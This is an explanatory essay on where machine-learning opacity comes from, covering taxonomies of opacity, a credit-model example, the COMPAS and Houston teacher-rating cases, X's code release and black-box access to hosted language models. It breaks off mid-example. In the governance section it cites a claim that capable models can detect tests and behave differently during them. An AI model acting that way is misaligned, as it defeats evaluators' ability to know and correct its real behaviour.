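# Opacity in machine learning: where it comes from and whether transparency reduces it

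## What does it mean to call a machine learning system opaque?

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. Banks use it to score loan applicants, hospitals use it to read scans, and some courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Today's chatbots also depend on it. A machine learning system is opaque to someone, or popularly a "black box", when a barrier keeps that person from knowing how its makers built it or why it produces its results. The barrier may be a company's refusal to show its code, the number of calculations inside the system, or the person's own lack of training. Transparency means making information about a system available to some audience, whether or not that audience understands it.

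### How developers build a model

A trained model is the result of a long series of choices, called the development pipeline, and much of what people want to know about a system concerns those choices. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) illustrate the pipeline with a hypothetical loan-approval system. The team first decides whom the data should describe, such as residents of one state or people who have applied for loans before. It then draws a sample from that population and chooses what to record about each person, such as income, occupation, debt history and number of credit cards. One recorded fact, in this case whether the person repaid an earlier loan, is the label, which the model will learn to predict. Teams often skip these steps and use a dataset that someone else collected.

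Next, the team cleans the data by filling gaps in credit histories with estimates, merging detailed medical specialities into the single occupation "physician", and rescaling income to between 0 and 1. It then splits the data. With 1,000 people, it might use the records of 600 for training, 100 for validation (comparing candidate models during development) and 300 for a final test.

To train a model, the developers choose its type, often a neural network, which is a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. They also choose an objective, a formula that measures how wrong the predictions are. The loan example uses cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a person who repaid and 0 for one who did not, and p is the model's estimated probability of repayment, the loss for that person is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. For someone who repaid, the loss is about 0.11 when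 p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss over the 600 examples. The developers may train several versions and keep the one that does best on the validation data.

The team then tests the chosen model on the 300 held-back examples to see how it performs on people outside its training data. The team has to choose a measure of performance, since applicants care most about wrongful refusals and lenders about loans that go bad. Somebody must also choose the cut-off that turns a score between 0 and 1 into a yes or a no. The model is then deployed, with a screen for staff and perhaps a way for customers to appeal. The people who now apply may not resemble the people in the sample.

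Little of this history can be seen in the finished model. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues whose models both do worse for women. One model detects heart attacks, and adding more records of women improves it. The other predicts which job candidates are suitable, and adding more data on women changes nothing, because the model learned to discriminate from the human ratings used as labels. Someone who had both trained models but knew nothing about the labels would have trouble telling the two faults apart.

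### Opaque to whom?

Zednik (2019) observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training data, but that training normally determines the values of the parameters. So a person can build a system and still be unable to say how it solves its problem.

Zednik starts from a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, when writing about computer simulations in science. A process is opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes an element to be something like a step between input and output, and counts it as relevant if X could cite it to explain another step or the final result. On this definition, a system is always opaque to someone in particular. Because opacity depends on what X knows, a system can stop being opaque to X without being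 changed, for instance when X takes a course or reads a manual.

Taken literally, the word "all" makes nearly every computer opaque to nearly everyone. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) use a looser, more practical definition in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, in which an aspect of a system is opaque if some barrier stands in the way of knowing or understanding it. They add that the barrier can be partly objective. A deep neural network (one with many layers of units) is harder for anyone to follow than a set of hand-written rules, but either can be clear to an expert and opaque to a layperson.

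Researchers disagree about how far opacity depends on who is asking. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, criticise what they call the received view, on which neural networks are opaque by nature and simple models transparent by nature. They note that researchers who model human vision often regard deep networks as more transparent, because a network arranged somewhat like a brain can help to explain how a brain might see. Opacity therefore depends as much on the purpose of the person asking as on the machinery. By contrast, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes every system based on neural networks, including language models, as opaque both in practice and in principle. "In principle" is a strong claim. Humphreys does have a category for systems whose relevant elements a person cannot possibly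 know, but Zednik notes that this impossibility is practical and depends on the person's time, money and computing power. Better tools of analysis would then shrink the category, though nobody can say in advance by how much.

People also differ in the kind of explanation they want. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, gives the example of someone who is refused a credit card and asks why. That person wants reasons that could justify the refusal, not just a causal account of circuits and numbers. This is a sensible corrective to the technical literature, and it explains why the same system can trouble a customer but satisfy a programmer.

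### Burrell's three forms

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* is the sociological reference point for most of this work. It distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state conceals its methods. The second is technical illiteracy, because reading and writing code is a specialist skill that most people lack. The third is a mismatch between how these models work and how people reason. Training searches a space with as many dimensions as the model has parameters for values that lower the loss. These values need not stand for anything a person would recognise as a reason. Facchini and Termine make the same point about neural networks when they say that the parameters have only an instrumental meaning.

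The distinction is useful because the forms call for different treatment. Disclosure helps against secrecy and teaching helps against illiteracy, but neither does much about the mismatch. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies this thinking to governance by comparing six arrangements for overseeing AI. At one end is COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its method is a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if given access, so forced disclosure would largely solve the problem. At the other end are the most capable recent models, which can detect a test and behave differently during it. Rost argues that even full access to their weights and training logs is not enough. Burrell's list has no obvious place for such models. Rost did all the ratings alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

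The term "technical illiteracy" is easy to misuse. It places the barrier in the person and can suggest a ranking with experts at the top and the public at the bottom. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), which draws on a coding of 58 papers about interpretable machine learning and its users, objects that scales from novice to expert leave out the tacit knowledge and lived experience that people bring. A loan officer with twenty years of experience and no statistics may recognise a senseless refusal faster than the engineer who trained the model, who may know little about lending.

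People also need different levels of description. Facchini and Termine distinguish five levels for describing a computing system, from a general account of its functions, through procedures, algorithms and program code, to its physical execution on hardware. A biologist who wants to predict cancer may need only the most general level. Someone checking the reliability of the training procedure will probably want the algorithms and the code. So a person who cannot read code may still understand what matters to them, because illiteracy is a barrier only when they lack a skill their own question requires.

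### Eight sources in three groups

Mann and colleagues found that earlier schemes each left something out, and they compiled eight sources of opacity and suggested a remedy for each. They group the sources by where the barrier arises: in the system's structure (architectural), in the means available for analysing it (analytical), or in the social arrangements around it (socio-technical).

Two sources of opacity are architectural. The first is complexity, which comes from the number of parts and the ways they interact, as in a neural network with millions of parameters. The suggested remedy is to simplify either the model or the explanation people get of it. A counterfactual statement simplifies the explanation by naming one change to the input that would have altered the output. The second source is foreign representation, where a system stores information in a form that people do not use.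 A network may have learned a pattern that corresponds to the concept "tree" but spread it over many numbers, and some networks respond to subtle patterns in images that mean nothing to people. Mann and colleagues propose mapping the patterns onto human concepts where that works and coining new concepts where it does not. For high-stakes uses, they recommend considering an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly.

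They list three shortages under the analytical heading. The first is a lack of skills and background knowledge, which broadens Burrell's technical illiteracy to include ignorance of the field in which the system works. They note, for example, that most explanation methods serve computer scientists and neglect the doctors, clerks or members of the public who deal with the results. They recommend education, explanations made for particular groups, or leaving the matter to experts. The second is a lack of tools, without which even a skilled analyst may be unable to understand a system. An image classifier, for instance, remains opaque without software that shows which regions of an image decided its classification. The remedy is to develop such tools and make them available. The third is a lack of resources, where a method exists but the analyst doesn't have the computing power, time or money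 to run it. The remedy is either to raise the budget or to choose a model or explanation method that needs fewer resources.

The socio-technical sources of opacity lie in how people work together or fail to. Epistemic dependence arises because nobody can master every part of a modern system. Programmers, for example, routinely use libraries of code they have never read. Experts can make the whole system more transparent by pooling what they know, though it still won't be transparent to any one of them, and laypeople can rely on trustworthy institutions. Mann and colleagues think we may have to accept the dependence that remains. Lost knowledge affects old programs in COBOL, a 1950s language that many businesses still use as its last experts retire. The main precaution is good documentation. Intentional concealment is what Burrell calls secrecy. Campaigners have tried to counter it by reverse-engineering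 SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring system, and other responses are legislation, open-source software and whistle-blowing. People can also conceal things for innocent reasons, as when a friendly interface hides machinery that would only confuse the user.

These categories overlap, as Mann and colleagues acknowledge. Complexity could be called analytical, since it is a barrier only to minds of limited capacity, and lost knowledge is a kind of missing knowledge. They propose a rough order of diagnosis, which starts with whether someone is hiding the system and then considers whether it is opaque to relevant experts. If experts understand it, the layperson probably lacks skills, knowledge or tools. If they don't, the causes to consider are complexity, foreign representation and dependence on others. This order is sensible, but a person who stops at the first positive answer may remove one barrier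 and then meet another. The remedies are also initial suggestions that practitioners have yet to validate.

### Access, link and semantic opacity

Facchini and Termine describe opacity in terms of what a person fails to understand. Access opacity is a limited grasp of the system's parts and what each does. Its causes are essentially Burrell's three, but Facchini and Termine apply them separately to the training data, the training procedure and the trained model. The training data, for example, can be inaccessible because the developer withholds it, because there is too much to check, because the system learned in an open environment such as the web and nobody can reconstruct what it took in, or because processing has irreversibly turned the data into a format no one can read.

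Link opacity concerns the world outside the machine. A model may predict something well and still give no usable information about why it happens. Facchini and Termine use a distinction between seeing and doing to explain this. A lender who sees a low income can use a credit model fitted to past records to estimate the risk of default, because low incomes and defaults go together in those records. But the model can't, from those records alone, predict what would happen if someone raised that person's income, since income may merely accompany whatever causes default. Facchini and Termine attribute this gap to AI's inability to form hypotheses. That part of their argument holds for a credit score, but it generalises badly from models that fit correlations to AI as a whole.

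Semantic opacity, the last of their forms, is the lack of a usable meaning in what the model has stored or in the steps by which it reaches an output. Unlike a rule such as "refuse if debts exceed income", a weight of 0.37 on one connection in a network comes with no interpretation.

Burrell's scheme is the easiest to use, and its idea of a mismatch covers both the mathematics and the human reader. Mann and colleagues lose some of this when they class complexity and foreign representation as "architectural" and then have to explain that people's limits also play a part. But their scheme includes how organisations work, such as dependence on colleagues, forgotten programs and budgets. Facchini and Termine say little about organisations, but they specify which component is obscure and whether the model helps us understand its subject. Müller classifies opacity by who is ignorant and whether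 they could find out. Opacity is shallow when only the user or the affected person is ignorant, standard when the experts are too, and deep when even the experts could not find out. Shallow opacity can involve power, since an institution can tell a customer "the system has decided" when it could look up the reasons if it chose.

Researchers disagree about whether link opacity is a separate kind of opacity. Mann and colleagues discuss it but leave it off their list of eight because they think it follows from complexity and foreign representation. An example from Facchini and Termine counts against this. A molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation leads to a disease may find a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple tests, no more enlightening than a deep network. A small tree is neither complex nor foreign, but it is still opaque for this purpose, so link opacity seems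 to need its own entry on the list.

### One credit model, four people

Suppose a bank buys a neural network that turns an applicant's details into a risk score. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses a lending system like this one to distinguish the roles people can have around a model. These include creating the model, operating it, making decisions based on it, examining it and being affected by those decisions. Zednik takes up the example and asks what people in each role must know.

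An engineer trying to correct a fault in a model has its code, data and weights, but also needs to find the internal quantities the model uses to turn an input into a score. The model's own structure makes these quantities hard to find.

By comparison, a loan officer seems to need to know little. A short course could teach that dates of birth are entered as year, month, day and that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. Explaining a refusal is harder. For *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) interviewed 53 employees and managers at a large bank and 11 people at the firm that supplied its lending system. The system's decision algorithms were comprehensible and verifiable, as European law required, but only a few people at the supplier knew them, and the supplier did not share them with the bank's managers or staff. The system was therefore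 opaque to the loan consultants, who could not overrule it, because the supplier concealed how it worked, and a simpler model would have made no difference to them. Other lenders leave more room for judgment. The research institute HIIG describes risk analysts who review each case themselves and make the final decision, and an obscure score does less damage where staff can depart from it.

A regulator, for example, wants to know whether the model treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. Strich and colleagues report that the system they studied learned that recent arrivals in Germany defaulted more often, and it then refused loans to anyone who had lived there for less than six months. The supplier's management board had to approve the new criterion. An examiner with legal powers can demand to see such a rule if it is explicit, but will need skilled staff, suitable tools and time to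 find it if it is implicit in a network's weights.

The refused applicant may not know that the lender used a model. *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), by the German financial regulator BaFin, reports that more and more banks use machine learning in lending without their clients knowing. Applicants want to know which facts counted against them so that they can change or contest them. Lenders have a motive to say little because, as Tomsett and colleagues note, an applicant who understood the model well might game it.

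| Person | What they need to know | What blocks them | What publishing code and weights would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which internal quantities produce the score | Complexity; foreign representation | Nothing, since the engineer has both |
| Loan officer | What the score means and why this customer got it | Concealment by the supplier; missing skills | Little without training |
| Regulator | Whether the model discriminates | Concealment, until the law compels access; then limited tools and resources | A good deal, with staff able to test the model |
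| Refused applicant | Which facts counted, and what to change or contest | Concealment; missing background knowledge; dependence on the officer's account | Almost nothing directly, though an expert could act for them |

Only the engineer in this table needs to examine the model's internal workings. Zednik remarks that most of the others need to look instead at the incomes, birthplaces and repayment records that the model's numbers represent. A regulator who learns that the model penalises foreign birth has learned the important thing, even without knowing how the weights produce that result.

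### Transparency, documentation, explanation, understanding

People often use these four words as if each implied the next. Tomsett and colleagues define some of them separately. They define transparency as the degree to which a system provides information about its inner workings and its training data, and an explanation as information about the cause of a particular output. Both terms describe the information provided, whereas an interpretation is the understanding that a person gains from an explanation.

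Documentation is a record that people write about a system, such as where its data came from and what uses the model suits. It is distinct from transparency, because a developer can publish raw weights without documentation, which is transparent but not very helpful, or write excellent documentation and never share it outside the organization.

People can also fail to understand a decision after receiving an explanation of it. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) reports fieldwork at a large German bank where an AI tool made the loan decisions from 2017. Whenever the tool refused an applicant, it produced a single page of bullet points giving approximate reasons, which management intended to help consultants understand the decision and pass it on. Many consultants could not understand the page. One described an applicant with an above-average income and no debts whose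 page listed an "unstable financial situation", and asked what that was supposed to mean.

The consultants were afraid of looking superfluous, so they kept the page out of sight, sometimes by leaving the screen turned away, and gave convenient reasons of their own, such as a new income threshold or a bad credit history. In one observed meeting, a customer who was told that his credit history was a problem replied that he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about, and the customer gave up, still puzzled. The system had produced an explanation, but the consultant gave the customer a different one, and neither helped him understand the decision. If he had believed the consultant, the result would arguably have been worse, because a convincing explanation that is not faithful (one that does not report what actually determined the output)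 leaves a person confidently wrong.

Most customers did not object. One told the consultant "I guess you know best", and since people rarely apply for loans, the consultants seldom heard that their explanations had failed. At a plant-breeding company in the same study, staff had to justify an AI tool's choice of seeds to colleagues they dealt with continuously. They too began with vague answers, about the colour of the seeds, but moved towards using the tool's actual output after their colleagues pushed back. Mayer and colleagues conclude that clients made better sense of decisions where the experts could learn what the clients needed. However, they focus on whether clients accept a decision and respect the expert who delivers it, and a client can do both while misunderstanding what the model did.

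## Why is code kept secret, and what does opening it reveal?

The firm that supplied the German bank's lending system kept the system's decision rules from both the bank and its customers. Owners of such systems usually defend secrecy by saying that the code is a trade secret, that people would game a system they understood, that attackers would exploit it, or that the data would expose private individuals. These reasons often justify hiding one part of a system but not the rest.

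### The case for secrecy and its critics

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes steps to protect. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reject the argument for trade secrecy but present it fairly in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. Northpointe built COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, on years of sociological research, and a company that must hand its formula to rivals has less reason to pay for such work. Rudin and colleagues reply that the courts do not need the company. On several datasets, models that use little more than age and counts of past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as complicated ones. A judge could memorise some of these models, and academics are willing to build them for free. This is a good answer for recidivism, where a small model works well,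 but it would not apply to a search engine or a large language model, which few universities could afford to build.

Whether the risk of gaming justifies secrecy depends on what the model measures. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, imagines a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. Anyone who discovered this could borrow a suit, but Kroll thinks the lender should have rejected such a model anyway, because nice clothes do not make a person creditworthy. If the model instead penalised late payments, an applicant who found out and began paying on time would be doing what the lender wants. But some systems have to rely on signals that are easy to fake. A spam filter classifies messages by wording that the sender controls, so its operator has a good reason to hide the current settings.

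Engineers discussing security often cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By the same reasoning, a company can publish its code while keeping its passwords secret. Outsiders may then find faults that the company missed, though Kroll notes that openness helps only if enough people examine the code. Attackers can also read about a fault before someone repairs it.

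Privacy is a strong reason to withhold records about patients or borrowers, but a weak reason to withhold the formula, which usually contains no one's records. However, a person may need other people's data to check how a formula has affected them, as a group of teachers in Houston discovered.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

A Wisconsin judge cited a report from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program, when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. The report rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. He could not find out how the software had weighed the facts about him, because its developer considered this a trade secret. He suspected that it counted his sex against him, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's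 *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017).

Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. Wisconsin's Court of Appeals asked the state's Supreme Court to decide whether the secrecy stopped defendants from challenging the tool's scientific validity, and whether COMPAS could lawfully take gender into account. The Wisconsin State Public Defender reproduces both questions in *Court of Appeals certifies issues challenging use of COMPAS assessments at sentencing* (2015).

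The court ruled 7–0 against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), and two justices wrote concurring opinions. The justices found no violation because the sentencing judge had also relied on independent factors. They allowed judges to consider the scores if they observed certain "limitations and cautions", as quoted in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). They also required warnings on the scores, as ProPublica reported in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's case page, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

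The reliance on other factors is hard to accept as a full answer. The judge needed the score only if those factors were not enough to justify the sentence, and in that case the score mattered and Loomis had no way to contest it. Warning the judge that the formula is secret does not help anyone determine whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. The developer of COMPAS had also said that he did not design it for sentencing.

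Courts can also give one party access to secret code without making it public. In *United States v. Ellis*, a court ordered Cybergenetics, which sells software for analysing DNA evidence, to disclose its code to the defence.

### What outsiders could work out about COMPAS

The ruling in Loomis cited an investigation in which ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among people whom the police did not arrest again, the tool had rated Black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. This difference in false positives is the investigation's best-known finding.

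Northpointe disputed the charge of bias using a different definition of fairness, that a given score should imply the same chance of rearrest whatever the person's race. Both sides could be right about the numbers. *What is "Fair"?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains that when two groups have different rates of rearrest, a tool that is fair in Northpointe's sense will generally have different error rates for each.

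| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500, of whom 300 are rearrested | 250, of whom 150 are rearrested |
| Rated low risk | 500, of whom 100 are rearrested | 750, of whom 150 are rearrested |
| Not rearrested | 600 | 700 |
| Share of these rated high risk | 200 of 600, or 33% | 100 of 700, or 14% |

A high rating means a 60% chance of rearrest in either group, and a low rating means 20%. Yet among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in the other group to get the high rating. Scores and later arrests were enough to discover this kind of disparity in COMPAS without seeing its formula.

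ProPublica also made a claim about the formula itself. It fitted a statistical model to the scores and concluded that being African American raised a person's score even after allowing for criminal history and sex. Because the formula was secret, ProPublica had to guess how COMPAS treats age. It sorted people into three broad age bands and treated everyone within a band alike.

Rudin and colleagues tested that guess against the maker's own documentation. COMPAS draws on up to 137 questionnaire items, which it combines into subscales. The documentation gives the raw score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum, which in simplified notation is

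score = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(vocational and educational problems) + w₅(history of noncompliance).

The weights are secret. But if someone has just been arrested for the first time and nothing else counts against them, both age terms equal their current age and the other terms drop out, so the score is −(w₁ + w₂) × age. On a plot of scores against age, such people should lie along a straight line at the bottom of the cloud of points.

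In the Broward data, the bottom edge falls more slowly as age increases. Rudin and colleagues estimate that the violence score falls by 0.205 for each year of age up to about 22, by 0.070 a year until about 34, and by only 0.026 a year after 48. An additional year therefore lowers the score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. Three broad age bands cannot capture the steep early drop. Because race and age are correlated in these data, a model that represents age incorrectly can attribute some of age's effect to race.

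They then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict what remained, with and without information about race. Including race barely improved the predictions. With one method, it reduced the typical error for the general reoffending score from 0.533 to 0.524. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once they account for age and criminal history.

This is a strong reply to ProPublica's claim about the formula, but it does not change the finding about false positives. Rudin and colleagues show that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Their reconstruction also has large gaps, because the public data contained none of the 12 vocational and educational items and none of the 10 on substance abuse. The questionnaire includes questions closely related to social class, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the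 minimum wage. Their account of the age curve depends on assumptions about the missing answers, and only the designers of COMPAS could confirm it.

The same secrecy makes individual mistakes hard to find. One man in the Broward records had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but a violence score of 1 out of 10. Rudin and colleagues could not tell whether someone had mistyped his record, the software had miscalculated, or the formula really does produce that score. With a 1% error rate in data entry and 137 independent answers, about three quarters of people would have at least one error on their questionnaire. Rudin and colleagues overestimate this when they suggest that such a rate could put multiple mistakes on almost everyone's. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on their paper, mentions a Mr Rodríguez, who lost his chance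 of parole because of an erroneous score.

### The Houston teachers

In 2011 the Houston Independent School District began rating teachers partly by their pupils' progress in standardised tests. It bought the ratings from the software company SAS, whose system, EVAAS, compares the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. The system divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and uses the resulting score to sort teachers into five bands. A teacher who scores −1.99 is rated "below" average and one who scores −2.01 is rated "well below", although the difference between the scores is meaningless.

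Teachers' appraisals and jobs depended on these bands. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In May 2017, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas decided which of their claims could go forward (*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, 2017).

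SAS had refused to show its algorithms to the teachers or the district. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to check them. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce the scores. The teachers' expert could not either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

Finding an error would not necessarily have helped a teacher. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. The judge, Stephen Smith, called this a "house-of-cards fragility". If each score depends on all the others, a teacher who wants to verify one needs the data behind all of them, including test results of children in other schools. Publishing the source code alone would not have been enough, and publishing the data would have conflicted with the children's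 privacy.

Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed by the time the controllers wanted their own tests. They had learned how the laboratory generally worked and had questioned its director, but an appeals court held that they were still entitled to test the result independently. Smith thought the teachers' position was worse in one respect, because drug tests are routine and widely accepted, while experts still disagree about whether test scores can measure how well someone teaches.

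The district argued that due process could not force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said those secrets did not give the district the right to violate its employees' rights. If a public body cannot make high-stakes decisions fairly with a secret algorithm, it has to drop the policy, and the company can keep its secret.

In a footnote, Smith cited Loomis as an example of courts beginning to face similar questions, and summarised it as allowing a risk score as a "non-determinative factor" in sentencing. The Houston district had made much the same defence, that a hearing officer could give the score as little weight as he liked. Smith did not believe it, given the district's targets for removing teachers with low scores. The outcomes differ partly because the Loomis court accepted that the score was only one consideration, while Smith looked at how the district actually used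 it. Smith's approach seems better, since people may still follow the score even when their own policy calls it one factor among many.

The teachers' victory was narrow. Smith rejected their claim that EVAAS was irrational, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" and one of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The ruling also came before any trial. Smith recognised a teacher's interest in checking that SAS had used the right data and calculated correctly. A teacher with full access to a correct calculation could still have a good complaint about what it measures.

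### Who decided to use it, and what did they write down?

Kroll would say that a dispute over SAS's equations risks overlooking the people who acted on them. The district chose to buy scores it could not check, wrote the dismissal policy and set the targets. In Kroll's view, opacity comes from the power that a system's controllers have over the people it affects, and calling the system inscrutable excuses the controllers. They must have had some reason to think the system fit for its purpose, so they should disclose who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they know that the system works. Publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

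This argument is persuasive about responsibility but less so about what anyone can find out, because it assumes that the reasons exist somewhere in a usable form. Kroll believes that information about the design process almost always exists, but admits that poorly documented development is remarkably common.

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman used open-records laws to ask state and local agencies across the United States about predictive programs in fields such as criminal justice and child welfare. Few agencies could explain how their program was built or how well it performed. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which used a model to screen reports of child abuse and neglect, was an exception. Some contractors and agencies invoked trade secrecy. Other agencies had no useful records, either because nobody had written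 any or because the agency had never asked its supplier for the design and test documents.

Public records laws generally give the public a right to documents that an agency already holds, but don't require the agency to obtain others. The Houston school district turned down repeated public-information requests about EVAAS, saying the material was a trade secret and not in its possession. A public body can most easily prevent this before the purchase, when it can still refuse to sign a contract that doesn't give it the documents it will later need.

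### What X published

Companies sometimes open their code voluntarily. In March 2023 Twitter, now called X, published much of the code that chooses posts for its main feed. Readers could see that the system gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from others. A neural network then estimates how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, or respond in other ways. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results to score each post, ranks the posts by score, and then filters them.

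The weights matter as much as the code. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 3% chance of each for post B. If a like and a reply each count for one point, A outscores B, 0.11 to 0.06. If a reply counts for ten, B outscores A, 0.33 to 0.20. The published program would be identical in both cases. X did release a set of weights in 2023, which showed that it valued replies well above likes. But it could change those weights at any time without changing the code.

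Readers also found labels that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. X said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and it removed them. Publishing the code exposed the labels and forced the company to explain them in public, but outsiders could not verify the explanation because they could not see the system running.

The release did not include the ranking network's training data or trained parameters. Without those, a reader can learn that the system predicts replies but not which posts it predicts will get replies. X published code again in 2026, for a newer system that leaves more of the ranking to a single large network. That makes the code shorter and easier to read but less informative, because the parameters now determine more of the feed.

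### Models on someone else's server

Customers of many language models get neither the code nor the parameters. They send text to the provider's server and receive text back. This is called black-box access. They cannot see whether the model is the same one they used last week.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, was an early demonstration of the problem. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models on the same tasks and found large changes. GPT-4's accuracy on a test of identifying prime numbers, for example, fell sharply. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the original test contained only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored perfectly. GPT-4 may have changed its habitual answer without losing any skill. Either way, the change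 affected any business whose software depended on the old answers. Providers have since offered dated versions that customers can use for a while, but once a provider retires a version, nobody outside the company can repeat results obtained with it. Kroll regards reproducibility as a design choice, which in this case the provider makes for all its users.

The model can also stay the same while its instructions change. Providers commonly place hidden text, called a system prompt, before the user's message. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. Users noticed the strange answers at once but could not have told from the answers alone whether someone had altered the prompt or retrained the model.

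A provider may also not be serving the model it advertises. Many companies sell access to models whose parameters are public, and they can save money by running a compressed copy, in which each parameter is stored less precisely. A customer cannot detect this by comparing two answers, because language models choose their words partly at random and even identical copies will differ. *Model Equality Testing* (2025), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, therefore compares a set of answers from the service with a set from a reference copy of the model, and tests whether the difference between them is larger than chance could plausibly produce. Several commercial services offering Meta's Llama models failed the test. Their customers were not getting quite the model that Meta had released, though this does not prove fraud, since a difference in software or settings can also change the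 output.

The test needs a trustworthy reference copy, which outsiders do not have when a company keeps its parameters private. A determined provider could also evade it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues found that tests based on text alone have trouble detecting a lightly compressed model, or a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. They suggest using specialised hardware that can certify which program it is running, though the provider would have to agree to install it.

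## Why can a fully open model still be hard to understand?

If X had published the parameters of its ranking network along with the code, an outsider with enough computing power could have recalculated the score of any post. But the outsider would not have learned from the parameters why one post ranked above another. The same problem appears in networks small enough to run on an old laptop.

### 79,510 numbers

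Students of machine learning often begin by training a network to recognise handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the network takes in 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Suppose it has 100 hidden units, which sit between input and output, and 10 outputs, one for each digit. A hidden unit multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. Each output adds up the hidden units' values in a similar way, with weights and a bias of its own, and the largest output is the network's answer. The number of parameters is therefore

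100 × (784 + 1) + 10 × (100 + 1) = 78,500 + 1,010 = 79,510.

At one parameter a second, a person could read every parameter of a model with about 80,000 of them in about 22 hours. The largest open language models have more than a trillion parameters, which would take over 31,000 years to read at the same rate.

The number of weights is only part of the difficulty. A city's telephone directory may hold more numbers than this network, but each entry means something on its own, while a weight means something only in combination with other weights. A weight's place in the list is also arbitrary. As Søgaard (2024) points out in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so two published files may look nothing alike and still describe the same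 network.

### Inputs that matter only together

Suppose a model has to sort coloured objects, an example Søgaard also uses. It should output 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. The answer is 1 when exactly one of the statements "it is red" and "it is a box" is true, a pattern that logicians call exclusive-or.

| | Cylinder | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
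| Blue | 0 | 1 |

If all four kinds of object are equally common, half the red ones and half the blue ones get a 1. Colour or shape alone therefore doesn't help predict the answer, but the two together determine it.

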